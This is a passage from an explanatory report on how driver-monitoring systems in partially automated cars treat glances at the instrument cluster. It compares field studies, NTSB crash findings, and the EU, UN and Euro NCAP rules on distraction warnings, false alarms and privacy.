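Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria measured gaze and trust in real cars, though on closed tracks without other traffic. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, analysed 13 drivers on a track in Germany. A lane-keeping system steered at 60 km/h while drivers had no other task, read tongue twisters aloud from a phone, or typed them.

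Drivers looked up from the phone less often when typing than when reading, and the team took this absorption as a sign that they trusted the car. But on the questionnaire, fewer drivers reported trust when typing (three of 13) than when reading (six) or when they had no task (11).

The questionnaire is more believable than the gaze data here, because the drivers were typing on instruction and their gaze shows that they did as the experimenter asked. They may have felt uneasy because they could not watch the road.

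In a second test, *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) studied 14 drivers on tracks in Austria, using tasks that separate visual from manual demands. These are the results at 30 km/h, with trust rated from 0 to 5.

| Task | Average trust | Average look at the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 15.6 s |
| Finding screws in a bag by touch | 3.8 | 12.5 s |
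| Naming colours shown on a phone | 3.4 | 0.9 s |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 2.9 | 0.7 s |

Trust was lowest when drivers looked at the road least, the reverse of Hergeth's finding. In the two middle rows, looks at the road were about 15 times as long when drivers felt for screws as when they named colours, but trust differed by less than half a point, which was not statistically significant. How long drivers looked at the road depended far more on whether the task needed their eyes than on trust.

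Drivers also looked up more often at higher speed, without a detectable change in trust. While naming colours, they looked up about 15 times a minute at 30 km/h and 20 times a minute at 50 km/h. Even a trusting driver has more reason to look up in a faster car, because there is less time to correct an error.

Both tests are weak evidence about readiness. The takeover request came a fixed 20 or 30 seconds into each run, so drivers could learn when to expect it, which may be why they reacted in about a second. Neither test recorded looks at a status display.

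### Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

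The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, was distracted by the infotainment system and repeatedly looked away from the road, glancing back only briefly. The driver in the second, in Philadelphia, was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The car's monitoring system could not tell a phone held in the driver's line of sight from the road behind it, so it could record a driver reading messages as watching the road.

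Looking at the status display would not have helped either driver, because BlueCruise was still active, as automation is in the silent failures researchers stage in simulators. In both cases, the useful warning was on the road, where a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier.

The NTSB attributes the two crashes partly to overreliance. It infers this from what the drivers did, but a driver may look at a screen out of habit or boredom without trusting the car much. Two crashes also don't show how often other drivers looked away in the same way without harm.

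### What road recordings leave out

No study described here reports both trust and looks at the status display for the same drivers on the road.

| Study | Looks at the status display or cluster | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gershon and colleagues | Yes, around takeover requests | Not reported |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Yes, around takeover requests | Not reported |
| Strayer and colleagues | Not reported | Repeated surveys |
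| Reagan and colleagues | Not reported | Surveys of attitudes to technology before and after |
| Morales-Alvarez and colleagues | Not reported | Ratings for each task |

Even with both measures, researchers would struggle to tell why a driver looked at the instrument cluster, because it shows the speed as well as the automation status. The Super Cruise team also counted looks at the steering wheel as looks at the cluster. Subtracting the same driver's looks at the cluster in manual driving would not isolate the status checks, because drivers probably check their speed less when the car controls it.

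Failures without a warning are too rare for studies of this size to record many. Suppose one happens every 100,000 miles. The regulator's study, with 70,384 automated miles, would have about an even chance of recording none. The Super Cruise drivers averaged 394 miles a month with the system on, so collecting 20 such failures would take about 5,000 driver-months. Researchers therefore study takeover requests, which are common but alert the driver to a change. Crash investigations cover unannounced failures but leave out the drivers who noticed in time, whose gaze would show what good monitoring looks like.

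Drivers' trust at the moment of a glance is also hard to measure, because occasional surveys miss brief changes, and asking questions during the drive can prompt drivers to look at the display.

As a compromise, researchers could show drivers short clips of their own commute soon after they park and ask how much they trusted the car during each clip. Drivers' memories would be imperfect, but researchers could match each rating to the gaze recorded at the time. Because commuters drive the same road every day, researchers could also compare a driver's glances at the display on the same quiet stretch when trust was high and when it was low.

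## Rules and designs for driver monitoring systems

A driver monitoring system can measure where a driver is looking but not why, so its rules must specify in advance whether a look at the instrument cluster counts as distraction. European rules differ on this.

### From camera image to warning

Most systems use a small infrared camera near the instrument cluster or the rear-view mirror. Software finds the driver's face in each image, estimates which way the head is turned, and uses the pupils to estimate which way the eyes point. It then projects a line from the eyes into a model of the cabin to work out what the driver is looking at. A timer runs while the line points to an area that counts as a distraction, and the car warns the driver when the timer reaches its limit.

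Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the consumer programme that gives new cars in Europe star ratings, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head to look away, from "lizard" movements, in which the driver moves mainly the eyes. Drivers check the instrument cluster with a lizard movement. A system that can't track the eyes, perhaps because of dark sunglasses, and relies on head direction instead will therefore miss most of these checks.

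Even a working eye tracker may record a look at the cluster as a look at the road, or the reverse. The prototype in *Shift the gaze* (Illgner, Miličić and Baumann) had a camera on the rear-view mirror, took 12 images per second and had an average error of 5 degrees. If, as before, the cluster begins 5 degrees below the lowest part of the road the driver watches, random vertical errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees would put about 31% of looks at these two places in the wrong area.

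The timer that measures how long a driver looks away from the road also needs a rule for interruptions. If a blink or a faulty image restarts the timer, the car will miss long looks away. The timer can ignore short interruptions, but if the cutoff is too long, it will also ignore real glances at the road, and the driver will get a warning for a long look away that never happened.

### The EU rule and the 30-degree line

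The EU has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical requirements. They divide the cabin into areas by their angle from the driver's eyes and require a warning only for looks into "Area 3", which starts 30 degrees below eye level. By default, this area excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and places far off to the side.

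At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks into Area 3 continuously for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. Under the basic limits, a driver at 49 km/h can travel about 82 metres without looking up before the car must warn them, compared with about 49 metres at 50 km/h.

Whether the cluster is in Area 3 depends on the shape of the car. If it is 75 cm in front of the driver's eyes, only the part more than 43 cm below eye level can be in Area 3, and the margin around the windscreen may exclude some of that. The official test includes the cluster among the places a test driver stares at, but only "when possible" within Area 3. The test excludes head-up displays and displays that cross the base of the windscreen. The car in Illgner's study showed its automation status on a panoramic display along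 the bottom of the windscreen, so the test would probably exclude it.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) criticised a late draft of the rule for covering little more than looks at the driver's lap and feet. It objected that the draft required no warning for long looks at the dashboard or infotainment screen, and that its 6-second limit was too long for urban traffic. The adopted rule kept that limit. These gaps are serious for anyone worried about touchscreens, but they also mean that drivers of many cars can check the automation status without setting off an alarm.

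The EU rule allows manufacturers to let the distraction warning switch itself off while a Level 2 system with its own appropriate monitoring is active, or while a system does all the driving under similar conditions. In March 2026, the United Nations adopted a regulation based on this rule, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), a page on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs.

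### The UN rule for Level 2 cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road after the driver has looked away from every area relevant to driving for 5 seconds. The 2024 text expressly excludes the dashboard and instrument panel from those areas. A driver who spends 5 seconds reading the instrument panel to find out why lane centring has disengaged therefore gets the same prompt as a driver who looks at a phone for that long.

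If the driver keeps looking away, the car must add a sound or vibration within another 3 seconds. Within 5 seconds after that, it must tell the driver to take back control. It must begin an emergency response that can bring it to a stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver first looked away. At 110 km/h, the car can travel 153 metres before the first request and 550 metres before the emergency response.

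The same regulation requires the car to inform the driver whether each function is active or on standby, whether the system has reached a limit, and what manoeuvre it plans. However, the time drivers spend reading this information counts as disengagement. Keeping each message short enough to read in a second or two would make the two requirements compatible. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 road study in which looks of more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

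UNECE adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that these extensions brought Level 2 too close to automated driving. A separate supplement to the 2024 text, sent for a vote in November 2026, changes the paragraphs that define visual disengagement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The treatment of the instrument panel may therefore change.

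### Euro NCAP's middle position

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers want high star ratings. Its driver engagement protocol treats a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction. Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period count as a short distraction, although a manufacturer may propose another way to detect it.

The protocol lists the instrument cluster and the mirrors as "driving task" locations. Manufacturers may treat looks at the cluster differently from looks at the infotainment screen, and they earn no points for warning drivers about looks at the cluster. They earn points for making emergency braking and lane support more sensitive while the driver is looking down. The collision warning or automatic braking must then start at least 0.2 seconds earlier, and a car at 80 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time.

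This seems the most sensible of the European approaches. A driver reading the instrument cluster can't see the car ahead brake, whatever the reason for the look, so the car has to compensate. But it doesn't need to warn the driver for looking at the cluster, since checking it is part of the driver's job.

Euro NCAP also awards points for showing the status of driver assistance no more than 30 degrees below eye level. A display in this position is above the EU's Area 3, so the EU rule does not require a warning when the driver looks at it, although a manufacturer may add one.

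Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades Level 2 systems separately. Its distraction tests count only looks unrelated to driving, so they ignore checks of the instrument cluster. Manufacturers may relax the limit for a long look from 3 to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions, but must keep the manual-driving limit in at least one kind of demanding situation. The grading also rewards an always-visible status indicator and a sound or vibration when assistance drops out, which should reduce the need to check.

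### The United States and China

As of late 2026, the United States still appears to have no binding federal limit of this kind. If so, the limit for an American Level 2 car is mainly its manufacturer's choice.

China is writing its own national standard for Level 2 systems. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions of Regulation 171 before amending it again. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. In May, China's expert objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads did not fit the country's road classification. A car sold in both Europe and China may therefore need different monitoring software for each.

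### Thirty seconds of cluster checks

An invented example shows how the rules differ in practice. A Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h with worn lane markings ahead, and the driver wants to know whether lane centring is still on. She looks at the road for 2 seconds and then at the instrument cluster for 1.5 seconds, repeats this until she has done it eight times, and then looks at the road for another 2 seconds. Over these 30 seconds, she looks at the cluster for 12 seconds and the road for 18.

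The table also covers two other cases: the driver looks at a phone in her lap with the same timing, or she watches the road except for a single 5-second look at the cluster. The EU and star-rating rows assume that those requirements apply at that moment. However, a manufacturer may switch off the EU warning in Level 2 driving, and Euro NCAP tests cars for the star rating without lane centring.

| Rule | Eight 1.5-second cluster checks | Same looks at a phone | One 5-second look at the cluster |
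|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | No warning required | No warning required | Warning at 3.5 s, if the cluster is in Area 3 |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | 5-second limit not reached, but the manufacturer's rule for repeated looks may apply | Same as for the cluster | Warning by 5 s |
| Euro NCAP star rating | More sensitive braking, no points for a warning | Warning at about 24 s | More sensitive braking, no points for a warning |
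| Euro NCAP Level 2 grade | Ignored | Warning or intervention at about 24 s | Ignored |

The figure of 24 seconds comes from adding up the driver's looks away from the road. The first six total 9 seconds, and the seventh brings the total to 10 seconds at 24 seconds into the record. This depends on how long the driver must look at the road before the count resets, which Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets the manufacturer declare. If this reset time is 3 seconds, the driver's 2-second looks at the road do not reset the count, and the driver gets a warning. If it is 2 seconds, each look at the road resets the count, so the total never exceeds 1.5 seconds and the same driver gets no warning.

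Real checks are usually shorter. Super Cruise drivers also looked at the cluster about 16 times a minute just after a takeover request, but for only 0.84 seconds at a time on average. Eight such looks total 6.7 seconds, well under the 10-second limit. Frequent checking is therefore unlikely to reach the limit unless a confusing or wordy display makes each check slow.

A review for the European Commission found a stricter threshold in the research literature: more than two seconds looking off the road in any six. This standard would flag nearly every driver. The hypothetical driver exceeds it just after six seconds, during her second check. If a warning set at that level treated glances at the instrument cluster like glances at a phone, it would be useless for Level 2 driving because two ordinary checks could trigger it.

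The braking response is less intrusive because the driver may never notice it unless the car ahead brakes. To earn the points, the car must become more sensitive within one second of any continuous look away and stay so for at least one second after the driver looks back. In this record, each check makes the car more sensitive for at least 1.5 seconds, which adds up to at least 12 of the 30 seconds.

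### Can gaze predict the takeover?

The rules limit how long a driver may look away, but the driver's ability to take over is what matters. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this ability from eye movements in a Level 3 simulator. Participants watched videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages. Each had to take over four times, with 5 seconds' notice.

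For the 5 seconds before each request, the team measured the average area of the pupil, the average duration of fixations, and the average duration of saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. They combined the three into one score meant to reflect how well the driver was taking in the situation, giving more weight to measurements that varied more and overlapped less with the others. They then compared several machine-learning models that sorted takeovers by reaction time.

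The best model, LightGBM, was right in 81.8% of test cases and had an F1 score of 83.7%. The combined score contributed most to its predictions (29.4%). But the test set had only about 22 takeovers, a fifth of the 108, so 81.8% means 18 correct predictions. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 61% to 93%.

The data were also split randomly into training and test sets, so the model may partly have recognised individual drivers, like the trust estimator of Ayoub and colleagues. Wan and colleagues had already excluded 15 of their 42 participants because of missing or abnormal data, but a monitoring system in a car has to work for whoever is driving.

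Reaction time was the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button on a tablet, which measures how quickly drivers responded to the message, not how well they drove afterwards. None of the three eye measurements records where the driver was looking, so a long fixation counts the same on the road, the tablet or a video. The study therefore can't show whether glances at the status display help predict a takeover.

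A simple test would fit the model

takeover time = *a* + *b* × (share of gaze on the road) + *c* × (share of gaze on the display)

and check whether including the display improves predictions for drivers whom the model has never seen. Drivers would need a secondary task during the test. Without one, nearly all gaze that leaves the road goes to the display, so the two shares add up to almost 100% and the model can't separate their effects. A second model should predict the quality of the takeover, such as how close the car came to an obstacle, because a fast reaction can still be a bad one.

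Existing results weakly favour gaze at the road over gaze at the display as a sign of readiness. In the pedestrian experiment by Zhang and colleagues, time spent looking ahead explained about a fifth of the variation in detection accuracy. In the Japanese briefing experiment, however, two indices of how drivers scanned the road and mirrors were almost uncorrelated with takeover time. No comparable result shows that display glances add anything to road glances, so for now designers have no good reason to make a monitoring system treat display glances as proof of readiness.

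### Separate budgets and personal baselines

One design would set separate limits on how long drivers can look at the instrument cluster and at secondary tasks. For example, in any 30 seconds, a car might allow 10 seconds of looking at the cluster but only 4 seconds of looking at a phone or the infotainment screen. The car would tell a driver who exceeds the secondary-task limit to watch the road. A driver who exceeds the cluster limit probably can't tell what the automation is doing, so the car could say "Steering assistance is on."

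Euro NCAP already allows different detection strategies for the two kinds of look, but that doesn't show that the design works. The experiment on how cars group their functions gives the design some indirect support, because the right response to the extra status checks in the modular version was to make the display clearer rather than to warn the driver.

The system would likely fail when a driver holds a phone in front of the cluster, because the camera would count glances at the phone toward the time allowance for the cluster. Euro NCAP offers points for detecting phone use in this position, so manufacturers have a reason to work on it. A driver could also use up both time allowances in turn, so the car also needs a limit on total time spent looking away from the road. Spoken answers also carry a risk, since drivers in the experiment by Petersen and colleagues looked at the road less when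 the car gave spoken messages.

A personal baseline would compare each driver's gaze with their own usual pattern. If a driver normally spends 4% of the time looking at the cluster, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between journeys, a share of 9% is more than three standard deviations above normal. The same 9% may be ordinary for someone else. The large differences between drivers in the studies by Monsaingeon and Pipkorn support this approach, although neither study tested it.

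But a baseline records drivers' habits even when they are unsafe. In one group in the Volvo trials, drivers were distracted about 32% of the time from the first two weeks. A system that treated this level of distraction as normal would fail to warn drivers when it should. The remedy is to let the baseline make warnings earlier but never later than a fixed limit.

### Prompts and where to put them

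A car can also use a driver's gaze history to decide when to prompt them. In Level 3, a driver who has not looked up for five minutes could get a gentle reminder a minute before a planned motorway exit, while one who has just been watching the road would get none. In Level 2, the car could prompt the driver after several looks at a phone that were each too short to trigger a warning.

The best evidence for such prompts comes from the film experiment by Gerber and colleagues, in which drivers kept glancing up at regular intervals after interruptions to a video. The experiment did not test gaze-dependent prompts or takeovers. Drivers may also learn to glance only long enough to stop the prompts. In the Tesla trial, attention reminders became more frequent over the month while escalations fell, which is consistent with such learning.

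Regulation 171 suggests requiring a longer look at the road after repeated looks away. Euro NCAP's Level 2 grading offers extra points for a stricter measure, locking the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. A lock-out may be harder to ignore than another beep because it takes away something the driver values, but it also makes false alarms much more annoying.

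In a master's thesis, *Gaze-contingent interfaces*, Addi (2022) tested a warning that appears on whichever screen the driver is looking at. Sixteen Mercedes-Benz employees sat in a mock-up of a Level 2 car and did memory tasks on the central screen. From time to time, a picture of hands on a steering wheel prompted them to touch the wheel. In one condition, the picture always appeared in the instrument cluster. In the other, it appeared in the cluster or on the central screen, depending on which they were looking at.

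Participants took 79.3% less time to notice the warning when it followed their gaze. The drop is partly due to how Addi measured this time, which ran from when the eyes left the secondary task until they reached the warning. If the warning covers the task, the eyes hardly have to move. Participants did worse on the memory tasks with this warning, which could be a benefit in real traffic if it made drivers put the task aside.

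The bigger problem is that participants could touch the wheel without looking at the road. The simulated drive required no steering or braking, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been ready to take over. A better design might pause the task and darken the screen until the driver has looked at the road for a second or two. For a takeover request, the car should also use sound, in case the eye tracker has identified the wrong screen.

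### Confirming a manoeuvre by looking

Some Level 2 cars ask the driver to confirm a manoeuvre, such as entering a roundabout. Illgner and colleagues studied whether a driver's natural gaze could replace a button press as confirmation. In manual driving, people check for crossing traffic and then, just before they accelerate, look where they intend to go. If Level 2 drivers do the same, the car could treat this shift of gaze as confirmation.

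The final sample was 124 BMW employees who had already used adaptive cruise control and lane centring. In a moving simulator, half the systems required confirmation with the accelerator or a button. The others went ahead once the driver had looked in the required directions and the road seemed clear. Within each type, braking switched the automation off for some drivers but not for others.

Gaze data were available for 54 participants, all of whom could brake without switching off the automation. They shifted their gaze towards the planned path when they wanted to continue, and away from it towards possible hazards when the car tried to go but they did not want it to. In this case, gaze provides information about a driver's intention that a count of glances does not, because both the order of the glances and the situation matter.

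A working product still needs more development. An experimenter, rather than software, judged whether drivers had looked in the right directions. At 12 images per second, the eye tracker took only two or three images during a 200-millisecond glance. A driver may also look straight at an approaching cyclist without noticing her, so the right sequence of looks does not prove that the driver has understood the scene.

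The researchers planned for such errors. On two occasions, the gaze-based car set off although the way was not clear, and the driver had to brake. Drivers of this version braked more often in potentially hazardous situations when braking did not switch the automation off. This result is useful for other designs too, because it suggests that drivers who are unsure can slow down first and work out the automation's status afterwards.

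### False alarms

The EU rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms, but its official spot check tests only for missing warnings. The check is also lenient, because a system fails at a given location only if it misses the long look in the first test and in both repeat tests. A system that missed 30% of long looks at random would have a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of missing three in a row. With ten locations tested at two speeds each, it would pass the whole check about 58% of the time. Real errors are less random, since a camera that can't see the driver's eyes from one angle will probably fail there every time.

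The test driver does not have to wear glasses or have a beard. Euro NCAP is more demanding and requires systems to work with drivers of different ages, heights and skin tones, and with face masks, clear glasses and long beards. It also sends a test driver onto public roads to note irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while the driver is watching the road. The manufacturer can lose points for serious problems.

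Even with a low error rate, most warnings can be false, because an attentive driver is rarely distracted. Suppose a system checks the driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the driver is distracted in four of those periods. If the system detects 90% of distracted periods and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will give an average of 3.6 correct warnings and 7.1 false ones an hour. With about two in three warnings false, the driver learns to ignore them or turns them off, which the EU rule allows until the next time the car starts.

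A driver monitoring system that treated glances at the instrument cluster as distraction would warn careful drivers when they were checking whether they or the car was steering. These warnings might teach them not to check.

### Privacy

The EU rule lets the distraction warning system use camera images but not identify the person in them. The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, within a closed loop. A simple timer fits these limits because it can delete the data on each glance as soon as the glance ends. A personal baseline is harder to fit because it needs weeks of data and a way to tell who is driving.

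A car could link the baseline to a profile that the driver selects, without recognising the driver's face. A couple who share a car would then sometimes drive with the wrong baseline. Measuring a new baseline on every journey avoids this and stores less data, but the car would have little information about the driver in the first minutes. Trust estimators that add heart rate or skin conductance are harder to justify, because they collect more intimate data for a modest gain in accuracy.

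### Satisfying the camera

A limit on how long drivers can look away from the road does not ensure that they pay attention. Under the 5-second limit in Regulation 171, a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks away from the road, but lets them choose the method.

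A driver can also face the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that current monitoring can't directly assess this. Cameras can also misclassify a look at a phone as a look at the road, as the system in the Philadelphia crash could. Keeping within the limits does not guarantee a good response, since three of the Munich drivers hit the barricade in a car that warned them about long and repeated looks away.

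Monitoring systems could be improved by checking whether drivers look at relevant events. If the car's sensors detect a braking lorry and the driver does not look at it within a second or two, that is a better sign of inattention than gaze duration. This check would still miss drivers who look without understanding what they see, and it would sometimes wrongly flag drivers who saw the lorry earlier or in their peripheral vision.

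### Why trust should not relax a warning

Estimated trust is a weak basis for reducing false alarms. A manufacturer might want the system to wait longer before warning a driver who often checks the cluster, on the assumption that he distrusts the car and is therefore vigilant. But the checks may have another cause, and a distrustful driver may still miss the brake lights ahead.

The opposite policy, relaxing warnings for drivers who appear to have well-calibrated trust, is no safer. Even a driver who fully understands what lane centring can do may be reading a message when it fails. Estimators that recognise only a minority of distrustful moments would introduce further errors, and relaxing the warnings would also change the driver's gaze, which the estimate depends on.

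Failing to warn a driver is also worse than warning unnecessarily, because it can allow a crash rather than just annoy the driver. A longer limit therefore needs direct evidence that the situation is less dangerous, such as low speed or a clear road ahead. Euro NCAP takes this approach for Level 2 cars, tying any relaxation of the limit to conditions such as the time gap to the car ahead and whether pedestrians or cyclists are present.

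Estimates of trust could still be useful where a mistake does little harm. For example, the car could explain more clearly why it is slowing down if the driver seems to distrust it, or remind the driver of a limit of the automation before the next roadworks if the driver seems to trust it too much. In either case, the estimate should not change how long the driver may look away from the road.
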